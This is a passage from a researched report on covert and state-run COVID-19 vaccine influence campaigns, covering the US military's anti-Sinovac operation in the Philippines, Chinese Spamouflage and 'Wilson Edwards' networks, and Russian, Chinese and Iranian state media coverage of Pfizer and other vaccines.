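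The campaign continued, and early in 2021 Agranovich took Facebook's complaint to Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber. Reuters' sources describe a tense Zoom meeting between Facebook and the National Security Council soon after the inauguration, which was probably part of the same effort. A senior official described being shocked by the pig posts, because the administration favoured vaccines and feared that such messages would increase hesitancy in developing countries.

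By spring the Council had ordered the military to stop. One of the officers who oversaw the programme recalled an instruction to be "pro all vaccines". According to TimesLIVE, the campaign had also disparaged vaccines from rivals other than China, and the order covered those too.

But Reuters found that anti-vaccine messages continued through April, and other deceptive messages about COVID-19 continued that summer. It could not find out why. The Pentagon later told the Philippines that in August 2021 it had stopped its messaging about vaccines and the origins of the virus. If so, the military continued at least some of this work for months after the White House intervened.

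The people the campaign targeted knew none of this. Facebook published its findings on Fazze within three months of the first complaints from influencers, but it did not publicly connect the American accounts to the US military until November 2022, more than two years after it had warned the Pentagon. Health Undersecretary Rosario Vergeire told a Senate hearing that Philippine health officials had noticed false claims about vaccines at the time but thought they were "random" rather than organised (Morales, 2024, *Philippines seeking US clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation on Filipinos*).

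### What researchers saw in 2022

A senior defence official told Reuters that the complaints led to an internal review in late 2021, which found the anti-vaccine campaign and other messages unrelated to any acceptable military objective. This seems to be the review whose draft Nakashima describes. The draft concluded that the military had sometimes spread fictitious information, and attributed this to poor training and weak oversight of contractors. Two officials said that Pentagon leaders did little about it until outsiders published their own report.

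That report was *Unheard Voice*, published by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory on 24 August 2022. Twitter and Meta had removed two overlapping sets of accounts and shared some of the data with the researchers. The Twitter data consisted of 299,566 tweets posted by 146 accounts over ten years. Those totals overstate the size of the covert campaigns because they include accounts from the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an open US government messaging programme. The four covert groups that *Unheard Voice* describes were aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East, and had only 69 Twitter accounts between them.

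The operators of these accounts invented news outlets, gave their characters computer-generated faces and promoted petitions. Some accounts almost always posted in the first second of a minute, a sign of automation. The profile of one Twitter account, named "discoverer" in Arabic, had once openly identified it as a Central Command account based in Florida. Its operators later removed this information and used an artificial face. The researchers reported these clues but did not name a sponsor, and neither had the platforms at that point.

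*Unheard Voice* describes accounts that praised American aid and attacked Russia, Iran and China, criticizing China mostly for its treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. It doesn't mention vaccines or COVID-19, but TimesLIVE reports that the researchers had flagged some of the accounts involved in the military's campaign. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), published three months later and covering the same number of Facebook and Instagram accounts, says that the network posted about the pandemic and that Meta removed some of those posts as misinformation.

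Several things could explain why the researchers missed the vaccine messages. They received only part of the platforms' data, which may not have included posts that Facebook had already deleted. They also looked for themes partly by finding the most common hashtags and key terms, so they could easily have missed a minor theme. In the Central Asian group, posting peaked around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, long after the vaccine campaign had ended. The omission is consistent with vaccines being a small part of what these accounts posted, but it isn't good evidence of that.

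The researchers were even less likely to find the Philippine campaign, since none of the groups they identified targeted Southeast Asia. Meta also did not list the Philippines among the countries the network focused on. The #Chinaangvirus accounts stayed on X until Reuters asked about them.

### A small audience, as far as anyone knows

The accounts in *Unheard Voice* attracted very little interest. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared their connection to the US military. On Facebook, about 22,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's pages, according to Meta, and the operators spent about $2,500 on advertisements. Two of the network's videos got hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about Kyrgyzstan's reported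 ban on Russian war symbols and the other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

These figures cover the whole network and are little help in estimating how many people saw the pig memes. Nobody has published comparable figures for the Philippine accounts. Reuters found that the military's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but could not determine how many people had seen their posts or whether anyone had refused a vaccine because of them.

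### What officials left out in 2022

*Unheard Voice* embarrassed the Pentagon into a wider review. In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defence for policy, gave the military commands about a month to account for all their online psychological operations. A spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but cautioned against assuming that the department had run the fake accounts, according to Malay Mail (2022).

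Officials also told the Washington Post that in 2020 Central Command had used fake accounts in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu to counter the Chinese claim that the virus came from Fort Detrick, and that these accounts had spread truthful information from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That description may well be accurate, but the article did not mention vaccines, even though the Pentagon's own review had found the anti-vaccine campaign the year before.

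The public therefore heard from anonymous officials about truthful posts in 2022 and about posts on pigs and syringes in 2024. Insiders can reveal things that no outsider could discover, but they choose what to tell, and those who spoke to Reuters had their own reasons for talking. The diplomats, for example, had lost an argument with the Pentagon and may have wanted to show that they had been right. Their story is convincing because officers who had worked on the campaign confirmed it, even though it reflected badly on them.

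### An admission and a denial

The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied Reuters' investigation in public when it was published, and it gave Philippine officials the same statement it had given the press. At a Philippine Senate foreign relations committee hearing on 25 June 2024, a Department of Foreign Affairs official said Manila was still waiting for a formal reply. The defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, told senators that in that case "the burden of proof is on the asserter", according to Rocamora (2024), in *DFA waiting for US gov't to confirm or deny alleged anti-vax ops*.

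The Pentagon replied in a document with the same date. It acknowledged that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", conceded "some missteps", and called the messages "misaligned with our priorities". Neither government released the document. Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman, talked about it on a podcast in July. Reporters then read it and checked its contents with another source, according to Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort*.

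A Pentagon spokesman, Pete Nguyen, would not confirm the document but acknowledged that the department had distributed social media content about Sinovac's safety and efficacy. He said an initial review had found the US military "not responsible for the troubling social media content" about the Philippines that Reuters had quoted. He declined to say whether contractors or other partners had run the accounts that posted it.

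Nguyen's two statements can both be true. Contractors may have written the posts, which would make the denial only technically correct. Or Reuters may have matched the wrong accounts to its sources' descriptions, and the military's real accounts remain unknown. The first explanation seems more likely, because the accounts fitted the descriptions closely and the military relied heavily on contractors. The campaign's existence is no longer in serious doubt, and the Pentagon could settle which explanation is right by saying which accounts it paid for.

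### Was there a justification?

Pentagon spokeswoman Lisa Lawrence publicly defended the department by saying that China had started a disinformation campaign in 2020 "to falsely blame the United States for the spread of COVID-19", and that the department used social media to counter such attacks. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon defends anti-vaccine disinformation program in the Philippines* noted that the statement does not mention the Philippines or public health.

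This would justify a reply to the Fort Detrick story, but it is a poor reason to attack Sinovac, because a vaccine's safety has nothing to do with where the virus came from. Officers involved in the campaign gave Reuters a more plausible reason. One said the United States had not shared its own vaccines: "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's." Another said, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

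Their candour also makes it hard to accept the draft review's explanation that poor training and weak control of contractors led to the false messages. Contractors may have gone further than anyone intended in the messages about pigs. But creating doubt about Chinese vaccines was part of Braga's aim from the start, and the Pentagon went ahead despite the diplomats' objections.

The campaign's first months are easier to defend. In the summer of 2020 nobody knew whether Sinovac's vaccine worked, so it was reasonable to be wary of it, and it later proved less effective than the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. But the posts went beyond caution and called it fake. The defence was also weaker by March 2021, when Filipinos were receiving the vaccine with their own regulator's authorisation and most had no alternative. If the Pentagon had put its name to the warnings, Filipinos could at least have taken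 its rivalry with China into account.

Critics mainly argue that distrust of one vaccine spreads to others. Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Dartmouth, and other experts told Reuters that the campaign could have damaged confidence in the American vaccines that came later. Filipinos were already wary of vaccination after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016. The critics also cite Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. After this became known, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers. In 2014 the CIA promised not to use immunisation programmes as cover again, but this did not restrict what the military could say about a vaccine.

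Pakistan is an imperfect comparison, because the backlash there followed the exposure of the operation. The campaign in the Philippines was exposed only in 2024, when the worst of the pandemic was over. Pakistan's experience is more useful as a warning about how Filipinos might respond to future health campaigns, particularly American ones. Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, objected that it had been in America's own interest to get as many people vaccinated as possible.

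The diplomats' concern about credibility applies even to accurate messages. According to Nakashima, State Department officers had told the Pentagon not to promote American policy through invented people, because the United States did not want to be seen creating false grassroots movements. Some defence officials replied that giving up secret messaging altogether would leave it to China and Russia. Nakashima's sources mention infiltrating a closed terrorist chat group as a legitimate use, which is reasonable but very different from telling the general public of a friendly country not to trust a vaccine.

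### The Philippine inquiry goes quiet

Senator Imee Marcos, the sister of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, proposed the Senate inquiry four days after Reuters published its investigation, according to the Philippine Senate's *PSR No. 1052 filed by Sen. Imee Marcos to conduct an inquiry* (2024). Reuters' *Lawmakers push for probe into Pentagon’s anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024) reported that Representative France Castro filed a similar resolution in the House. At the hearing on 25 June, Senator Marcos called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

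The briefing note for the Philippine Senate's *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024) lists the committee's questions: whether the campaign had made Filipinos prefer other brands or refuse vaccination altogether, whether it broke international law, and what legal remedies the Philippines might have. No committee report or further hearing on these questions appears to have followed.

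A possible reason, judging from the same note, is that it was an awkward time to pursue a legal claim against the United States. The committee's other business that morning was a clash eight days earlier in the South China Sea, in which the Chinese coast guard had boarded Philippine boats and a Filipino had reportedly lost a finger. Senators were to discuss when the Philippines should invoke its mutual defence treaty with the United States.

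### The rules after 2022

The senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon had withdrawn the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the policy restricts "broad population messaging" of the kind used against vaccines. The Pentagon has not published these rules, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are or what exceptions they allow.

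Congress acted more openly, ordering the Pentagon in December 2022 to list every part of the department that conducted influence operations online and to assess how well it supervised them. The U.S. Code also requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of starting a new psychological operations plan, and to describe its audience and tactics. This rule would make it harder to run a campaign against a vaccine without Congress finding out, though it doesn't forbid one.

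It is unclear whether the Pentagon's own limits are still in force. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now called the Department of War, ordered it to return to the term "psychological operations", which "military information support operations" had replaced in 2010. He also told officials to revise the main instruction on the subject, which dates from 2016, and to complete the change of name by the end of September 2026. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) says the two terms mean the same thing, and mentions neither embassies nor broad messaging. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025) mentions the Sinovac campaign but reports no change to the limits that followed it.

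In 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable telling them to coordinate with the military's psychological operations staff against anti-American propaganda, Satter reported for Reuters. He also encouraged them to work with local influencers and academics, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In 2020, by contrast, diplomats were trying to stop the military. Diplomats told to cooperate may find it harder to object, and it is unclear from either account of the cable whether an ambassador can still refuse.

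In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services to the military. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, found that the company was running Google advertisements for seven news sites with technical links to older Pentagon-sponsored sites. One of the seven publishes in Tagalog and other languages. DiResta, who had worked on *Unheard Voice*, cautioned that buying advertisements does not prove that the company controls what the sites publish.

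The newer sites seem to pay for an audience rather than use fake people to promote their articles. Posts from their main X accounts have had more than 67 million views. DiResta examined 42 articles from one site, aimed at Latin America, and found that most were factually sound but consistently chosen or framed to make China look bad. The two sites whose disclosures DiResta describes acknowledge US government funding but do not mention the military. Several readers on X suspected that someone was paying to show them the posts, but DiResta found only one who correctly named the US government.

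## Chinese networks traced through their public posts

Graphika uncovered the pro-Chinese network it calls Spamouflage by studying public posts. Its researchers could show that many accounts were working together, but they could not see where the operators logged in, and so could not identify them. In January 2021 the network posted two videos attacking the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. These were a tiny part of its output, most of which concerned the United States or Hong Kong.

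### Starting from a known account

An outside investigator needs a seed, an account already known to be connected to a campaign. Graphika got its seeds in August 2019, when Twitter, Facebook and YouTube removed accounts belonging to a Chinese state-linked operation. Graphika studied those accounts' activity and found a second, "far less professional" network that boosted attacks on Beijing's critics, according to its *Spamouflage*. The name combines "spam" and "camouflage" because the accounts hid their political videos among scenery and clips from TikTok.

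The next step is to look for the same material elsewhere. In February 2021 Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng, in *Spamouflage Breakout*, described a Twitter account under the name He Jingrun, with a photograph of a young woman taken from the internet. It posted videos without their opening titles, probably to hide where they came from. The researchers found the complete versions on accounts they had already connected to the network. (Ben Nimmo led investigations at Graphika before he moved to Facebook.)

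Shared typing mistakes and the timing of posts also helped link accounts. Four Facebook pages posted the same saying, with an identical typo, on the same day. A Twitter account and a Facebook page repeatedly posted the same material about Hong Kong within minutes of each other. In one case the tweet appeared three minutes before the Facebook post, and in another it appeared eleven minutes after, so one user was probably not just copying the other.

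Many accounts also showed signs of previous owners. A YouTube channel called Ben Parmenter had posted Indonesian videos in 2017, then nothing until October 2020, when it began posting political videos in Cantonese. On Facebook, pages created under the names of young Bangladeshi men had Chinese names a few weeks later. Four of these pages were created on the same day and renamed within two days of each other. Graphika concluded that the operators were buying used accounts and pages in bulk. A few of the more convincing Twitter accounts seem to have been hijacked from real users.

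Bought accounts can mislead investigators, however. One batch of Twitter accounts had fragments of Bram Stoker's *Dracula* in their profiles, which Graphika traced to a single online edition by matching its line breaks. But other accounts with the same fragments posted pornography or advertised Turkish chat services. The quotations probably came from the company that made the accounts, which also had customers with no interest in China. Nimmo and colleagues therefore used content only to find candidates, and required several behavioural signs before counting an account as part of Spamouflage.

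Kao's *Astroturfing* describes how the news organisation ProPublica traced a pro-Beijing Twitter network that praised China's handling of the pandemic. ProPublica used software to find accounts that liked and retweeted a known fake account, then to see what else those accounts promoted. It collected millions of interactions and identified more than 10,000 suspicious accounts, of which about 2,000 clearly formed one network. Other researchers sort accounts using formal statistical measures of similarity.

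### Two videos about Pfizer

Spamouflage posted its first known video against the Pfizer vaccine, "Vaccines will not get America out of this mess", on 12 January 2021. It said the vaccine's safety "was in doubt, but it was quickly approved". A second video, on 21 January, said regulators had approved the vaccine hastily despite serious risks. FRONTLINE's *Chinese Spam Network Aims to Discredit U.S. COVID Vaccine and Response* (2021) noted that the videos offered no evidence that the vaccine was unsafe. Another headline from the network, "'Emergency use' is not the same as 'official approval'", was correct, since the vaccine then had only emergency authorisation. Chinese state media were openly raising doubts about Pfizer in the same period.

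Graphika thought the videos were probably a response to bad publicity for Sinovac, whose vaccine had shown an efficacy of only about 50 per cent in a Brazilian trial. The dates support this less well than the report's summary suggests. According to the summary, the network began attacking Pfizer after news of the trial emerged on 14 January, but the first video appeared on 12 January, a day before the news stories that Graphika cites. The operators may have heard about the result early, or they may have had another reason to attack an American vaccine that week. The second video fits Graphika's explanation better.

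The network paid far more attention to America's handling of the pandemic. It had defended China's response since February 2020, and in June it started making English-language videos that contrasted Chinese order with American chaos. One from November claimed that the US strategy included drinking hand sanitiser, according to FRONTLINE. The videos were poorly made. A synthetic voice read "U.S. government" as "us government" and the American death toll as "three hundred and twenty-four zero zero zero". A video about the Midwest showed Boris Johnson and Spanish ambulances.

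Graphika collected more than 1,400 different videos from the year to 26 January 2021, and reported only these two attacks on Pfizer's vaccine. It had certainly missed some videos, because the platforms were deleting accounts quickly. But Google's figures also suggest that vaccines were a minor theme. In February 2021, Google removed 938 YouTube channels linked to China. Most carried spam about music and lifestyle, and only a "very small subset" discussed the American vaccine rollout and current events (Huntley, 2021, *TAG Bulletin*). In March it removed another 682, a few of which covered China's own vaccine efforts. Google's account is not fully independent, because it had leads from Graphika for the February removals, but it could see data about the channels that Graphika could not.

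### Who watched

Most of the network's audience consisted of its own accounts. On Facebook, its pages shared and commented on each other's posts, and Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that anyone else did. New YouTube channels usually had no subscribers, and their videos got a few dozen views, or a few hundred at most.

A few accounts got more attention in late 2020. A YouTube channel using the name and face of Li Jian-nan, a Taiwanese commentator who favours unification with China, got more than 1,700 views for a video about the American epidemic. Venezuela's foreign minister, who had 1.7 million Twitter followers, retweeted on four occasions an account that used a Chinese actress's photograph. Huawei's European account, with over five million followers, once retweeted a video about China's development from He Jingrun. Nobody knows how many of those followers saw the posts. Graphika did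 not report that the minister or Huawei shared the Pfizer videos, and it gave no view counts for those videos.

Chinese diplomats were the network's most consistent amplifiers. Graphika estimated that officials liked or retweeted the network's videos at least 400 times a month between September and November 2020, but found no evidence that they knew the accounts were fake. The officials may have thought the accounts belonged to patriotic members of the public, whose posts had the advantage of not carrying Twitter's "China government account" label.

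### Who ran it

Graphika could not tell who was behind the accounts. Nimmo told FRONTLINE that it was "hard to imagine something of that scale would be a bunch of amateurs". The operators produced several new videos a day in each of two languages, often within 36 hours of the events they covered. The Diplomat's *Beijing Is Getting Better at Disinformation on Global Social Media* (2021) pointed out that they also kept close to the official line on subjects of little interest to foreigners, such as a visit by Xi Jinping to Shanghai. All this indicates money and organisation, and the choice of subjects makes some state backing likely. But other researchers told FRONTLINE that it can be difficult to distinguish the Communist Party's campaigns from those of nationalist citizens.

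ProPublica had a little more evidence about who ran the Twitter network it examined. A Beijing firm called OneSight had won a contract in 2019 to increase the Twitter following of China News Service, a state-owned agency, and the fake accounts were promoting both the agency and OneSight. Kao calls it likely that the firm ran the accounts but acknowledges that the evidence is limited. The contract shows that a state body was paying for Twitter promotion, but not that it asked for fake accounts.

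The strongest evidence about Spamouflage came from inside a platform. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages and linked them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) describes groups of operators who posted in shifts, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. Groups hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, which disguise where a user is connecting from. Outsiders can work out the shifts from the times of public posts, but only the platform can see the servers. According to Michigan Public (2023), researchers had long suspected that the clusters were connected but could not prove it.

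Meta did not name the individuals or publish the evidence connecting them to the police, so outsiders have to trust Meta about that link, as they do for parts of the Fazze case. Its finding also covers a huge operation as a whole, so it makes Chinese state involvement in the Pfizer videos more likely but doesn't show who ordered them.

The published reports include almost no response from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington did not reply to FRONTLINE about the vaccine videos. OneSight declined to comment to ProPublica, and China News Service did not respond. Neither Graphika nor Meta published a denial from Beijing alongside its findings. The lack of a response is not an admission, but it leaves no official explanation to test against the evidence.

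### The Swiss biologist who did not exist

Another Chinese network that Meta exposed in 2021 focused on the origin of the virus, not vaccines. But it shows how much of a campaign an outsider could have detected and at what point they would have needed a platform's help.

On 24 July 2021, accounts in the name of Wilson Edwards, supposedly a Swiss biologist, claimed on Facebook and Twitter that the United States was intimidating World Health Organization scientists in order to blame China for COVID-19. The Facebook account was ten hours old. Within a week, Chinese state newspapers ran headlines about the alleged intimidation. On 10 August, the Swiss embassy in Beijing said it had no record of a citizen by that name, and Facebook removed the account the same day.

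Facebook then investigated everyone who had promoted the post. About half a dozen fake accounts shared it first, two hundred more liked it, and around a hundred posted a link to it the next morning. Meta's *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) says the company removed 524 Facebook accounts, 20 pages, four groups and 86 Instagram accounts.

The way the accounts shared the link revealed that they were coordinated. They pasted in the address that Facebook generates for mobile phones instead of pressing "share", and within minutes they added a link to the same Yahoo News article. One user might do this, but a hundred are unlikely to do it independently on the same morning. Anyone who could see the posts could have spotted the pattern.

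The same pair of links also appeared on the accounts of real people, most of them employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in more than 20 countries. Someone using an account in Indonesia pasted in the instructions by mistake. "Leaders and colleagues" were to forward the two links on "overseas social media accounts" and report the results by three o'clock the next afternoon. Meta said it had never before seen a campaign use a coordinated group of state employees in this way. The message is good evidence that somebody was organising the posts, but it does not identify its author.

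Meta found technical links between the Edwards account, the first fake accounts to share his post, and people, including employees, at Sichuan Silence, an information security company in China. Outsiders could not have found this connection. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Silence over the hacking of firewalls in 2020. OCCRP's *U.S. Hits Chinese Cyber Firm for Critical Infrastructure Attack* (2024) describes the company as a contractor for Chinese intelligence agencies. That makes it more plausible that a state client was behind Edwards, but the sanctions were unrelated to him, and a contractor can have several clients.

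Real users hardly responded. Links the network shared typically got fewer than ten reactions each, and Meta judged that almost all of the early spread on Facebook was fake. About 72,000 accounts followed the network's pages, but most were non-political spam pages, and the only page that took part had fewer than 100 followers. The story reached a wider public because state media repeated it.

Meta published the pairs of links so others could search for them elsewhere. It warned that matching content was not enough to attribute an account to the campaign, because real people share popular articles too.

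### A new network in August 2026

The warning applies to a more recent discovery. *China-Linked Social Media Network Seeks To Shift COVID Responsibility From China* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported on 7 August that at least 50 accounts and other assets on 10 platforms were claiming that American laboratories had developed the weapon that caused COVID-19. This campaign, too, was about the origin of the virus, not vaccines, and it had attracted little visible engagement.

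The network's accounts reused figures and wording from a release by Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence. The release, issued on 12 June, announced evidence of more than 120 US-funded laboratories abroad. Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, criticised it for echoing Russian disinformation. The accounts recast the laboratories as a "paramilitary biological network".

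FDD makes a good case that the accounts were coordinated. The same article, or parts of it, appeared on dozens of Tumblr and Facebook accounts, often within hours, and sentences from it became the titles of YouTube videos. Identical cartoons were posted on TikTok and YouTube.

Its evidence that the operators were Chinese is weaker. One TikTok account had its language set to Chinese, but many people outside China use that setting, and it is easy to fake. One YouTube channel had previously posted in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and Singapore, but a previous owner may have written those posts. Spamouflage's Ben Parmenter channel, for example, had old videos in Indonesian, probably because it had once belonged to somebody else. Another YouTube channel posted a cartoon containing simplified characters, which is better evidence of who drew it than of who posted it. FDD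 calls these traces the clearest evidence of a link to China, yet they come from three accounts out of at least 50.

The resemblance to Spamouflage is probably stronger evidence. In 2023, Meta had described that campaign posting one article across many sites and using an overlapping set of platforms, including Quora, Tumblr and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. An imitator could have read Meta's description, but had little obvious reason to copy such an unsuccessful campaign. Together, the clues make Chinese-speaking operators likely and a connection to Spamouflage plausible. They do not establish that the Chinese state was responsible, although the brief opens by saying that "China is still trying to shape the world's perception of the pandemic". FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (February 2026) was more careful, calling a separate network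 of more than 330 accounts "likely connected to China".

FDD describes itself as a nonpartisan institute working on foreign policy and national security. In the brief, it also recommends that US agencies warn law enforcement and intelligence services before releasing information that adversaries could exploit, and that they expose the campaigns that follow. An organisation that campaigns for stronger defences has some interest in finding threats, though FDD did admit that few people had responded to this one, and it criticised Gabbard's office for failing to anticipate the problem. The brief does not list the 50 assets or match any of them to an account that Graphika or Meta had already tied to Spamouflage. Either would let other researchers check the connection.

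## What Russian, Chinese and Iranian state channels said openly

Researchers already know who runs official accounts, such as an embassy's Twitter account, so they can count what those accounts posted without facing the attribution problem that Graphika could not solve. In the largest such count, the most popular Russian and Iranian posts about Pfizer's vaccine were overwhelmingly negative, but few state channels published plainly false claims. Most of the alarming stories were based on real events but left out context.

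### How the researchers counted

In March 2021, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the American think tank the German Marshall Fund, published a count of vaccine messages from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state channels. It used its own database, Hamilton 2.0, which collects posts from more than 900 Twitter accounts belonging to the three countries' officials, embassies and state media, along with some state news sites and YouTube channels. The Alliance searched for any word containing "vaccin" between 9 November 2020, the day Pfizer announced its trial result, and 9 February 2021, and found more than 35,000 messages. Most were tweets, although the Alliance gives two totals for these, 29,601 and 33,702, and does not explain the difference.

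Coders judged the tone of up to 50 of each country's most retweeted tweets about each of six vaccines. They had trouble telling positive tweets from neutral ones, so they combined the two into one category. They coded a tweet as negative if it mentioned a death or other adverse reaction, criticised the manufacturer over price or supply, or suggested that another vaccine was better. A complaint about Western bias against Sputnik V counted as positive or neutral for Sputnik V.

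Under these rules, an accurate report of an allergic reaction was rated as negative as a report of an invented death, so the coding measures tone and cannot show how much of the material was misleading. The Alliance also acknowledged that people tend to share alarming posts, so the most-retweeted ones may have been more negative than the rest. The coders read at most 150 of the about 2,500 tweets that mentioned Pfizer.

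### Pfizer came off worst

Of the 50 most-retweeted tweets about Pfizer from Russian state media, 43 mentioned an adverse reaction or something unfavourable about the company. The table shows how the Alliance described each country's popular tweets.

| Vaccine | Russian accounts | Chinese accounts | Iranian accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 86% negative | About half negative | 92% negative |
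| Moderna | 76% negative | Mostly positive or neutral | More negative from January |
| AstraZeneca | 28% negative | Mostly positive or neutral | Almost all positive or neutral |
| Sputnik V | Top tweets all favourable | Few tweets, mostly positive | Enthusiastic |
| Sinovac and Sinopharm | Rarely mentioned | None of 100 negative | Few tweets, none negative |

Russian accounts also posted 59 per cent of the 181 tweets that mentioned the death of someone who had received Pfizer's vaccine. The deaths were usually real, but the headlines often implied that the vaccine had caused them when this had not been established. On 1 February 2021, for example, the Russian state broadcaster RT suggested a link between the vaccine and the deaths of seven nursing home residents in Spain. RT added a note headed "additional context" that undercut the headline, but anyone who saw only the tweet would have missed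 it.

Some of the clearest falsehoods came from Iran. The Arabic account of the Iranian news agency Fars tweeted that Pfizer's vaccine had killed six people in America. Six participants had died during the company's trial, but four of them had received a placebo, and the authorities found that the vaccine had not caused the other two deaths. The Alliance read foreign-language tweets in machine translation and acknowledged that "killed" might be a translation error, but the tweet also didn't mention the placebo.

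The most-shared Russian tweets about Pfizer all came from state media, while those about Sputnik V all came from officials and embassies. The Russian embassy in Mexico posted only 46 tweets about vaccines, but they averaged 795 likes and 374 retweets, the highest engagement per tweet of any account in the study. Mexico was approving and buying Sputnik V at the time, so many of the people who liked or shared these tweets may simply have wanted to know when they could get the vaccine.

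### Coverage changed with the prospects of a deal

Russian coverage of AstraZeneca shows that tone could closely follow commercial interests. Early in the study period, Russian accounts used the word "chimpanzee" in 12 tweets about the vaccine. On 23 November 2020, Sputnik V's developers offered AstraZeneca one of the modified viruses used in their own vaccine. State media then stopped using the word. The two sides announced a partnership on 11 December, and many of the tweets that followed celebrated it, although AstraZeneca's vaccine still used the same chimpanzee virus. Fazze's chimpanzee memes began appearing on Instagram in large numbers three days after the announcement.

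Iran had no vaccine of its own to sell, and its coverage depended on what it could import. Its accounts were fairly balanced about Pfizer until mid-December, when officials said the country could not keep the vaccine cold enough. On 8 January 2021 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, banned American and British vaccines as untrustworthy, and coverage of Pfizer became uniformly hostile. But Iran still planned to import AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Iranian outlets that had regularly called it British began to call it Swedish.

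China and Russia each advertised their own vaccines and did little to promote each other's. Only about 6 per cent of Russian tweets that named a vaccine mentioned a Chinese one, and about 3 per cent of Chinese ones mentioned Sputnik V. These figures show no sign of a joint campaign against the West.

### Two other studies

Russian channels mostly advertised Sputnik V, and often disparaged Pfizer when they mentioned it. Gigitashvili and Ponce de León searched more than 200,000 tweets from 90 Russian and Chinese accounts for vaccine keywords, and found far more positive material about Sputnik V than attacks on Western vaccines. Their finding covers the whole output, whereas the Alliance's figure of 86 per cent covers only popular tweets about Pfizer, so the two are compatible. In the Alliance's data too, 57 per cent of the Russian tweets that named a vaccine mentioned Sputnik V. The real share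 was probably higher, because the researchers could not search for "Sputnik" alone without also finding the state news agency of the same name.

Both studies found that Chinese channels spent less effort attacking rivals. In Gigitashvili and Ponce de León's sample, Chinese diplomats in Europe never mentioned Western vaccines. According to RFE/RL, the US State Department similarly judged that China had briefly disparaged other vaccines, then decided it gained more by promoting its own.

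The EEAS report, which covers December 2020 to April 2021, is harsher. It describes intensifying "state-sponsored disinformation" and reports that the EU's database had gained more than 100 examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation about vaccination since the start of 2021. Without a count of accurate posts for comparison, these examples cannot show how typical such disinformation was. The report also cites the Alliance and DFRLab, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it appears.

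The EEAS also describes Russian attacks on the European Medicines Agency. In February 2021, Russian media reported that Sputnik V's developers had applied for European approval on 29 January. The agency denied it. The vaccine's official Twitter account later gave the date as 22 January, and pro-Kremlin outlets accused the agency of stalling. The EEAS acknowledged that the first claim may have been an honest mistake, but the outlets kept exploiting the confusion.

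Russian state media's favourable treatment of AstraZeneca did not last either. In March, they gave heavy coverage to a possible link between its vaccine and rare blood clots, and hardly mentioned Pfizer for the rest of the month. This was a genuine safety question, and European media covered it too. The Russian broadcasts combined it with footage of protests and police violence to portray an EU in chaos.

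### The deaths in Norway

On 14 January 2021 the Norwegian Medicines Agency reported on the 13 deaths it had assessed so far, all of nursing home patients over 80 who had died shortly after receiving Pfizer's vaccine. It said fever and nausea "may have led to the deaths of some frail patients", according to Euronews' *Norway adjusts advice for elderly and frail people after COVID-19 vaccine deaths* (2021). The agency had received reports of 23 deaths by that day and 33 by 17 January, according to Full Fact's *What you need to know about the claims 23 people died*.

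The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Chinese state, responded on 15 January with an editorial saying that "major US and UK media were obviously downplaying their deaths," according to Business Standard's *China slams US media silence over Pfizer vaccine deaths in Norway*. But Quartz noted that several English-language outlets had reported the deaths in Norway. The newspaper also complained that Western media had made a major story of the death of a Brazilian volunteer in Sinovac's trial, which turned out to have nothing to do with the vaccine. If Western media had done so, the complaint was reasonable, but the Global Times was encouraging readers to make the same mistake about Pfizer's vaccine.

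The Strategist's *Chinese and Russian influence campaigns risk undermining Covid-19 vaccination programs* describes how other state accounts took up the theme. A reporter for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN tweeted that 13 deaths from a Chinese vaccine "would have made headlines EVERYWHERE". She also posted screenshots of headlines about ten deaths in Germany, without mentioning that about 800,000 Germans had received the vaccine. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, retweeted her to his 877,000 followers. The Russian seller's Sputnik V account used a Chinese newspaper against an American competitor by sharing the Global Times piece as "A view from China on vaccine politics".

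On Facebook, public posts of the Global Times story received at least 7,200 interactions. The verified page of François Asselineau, a French politician, drew the most, followed by his party's page. The Strategist reported no sign that anyone had asked or paid him to post it, whereas Fazze offered influencers 2,000 euros for similar help.

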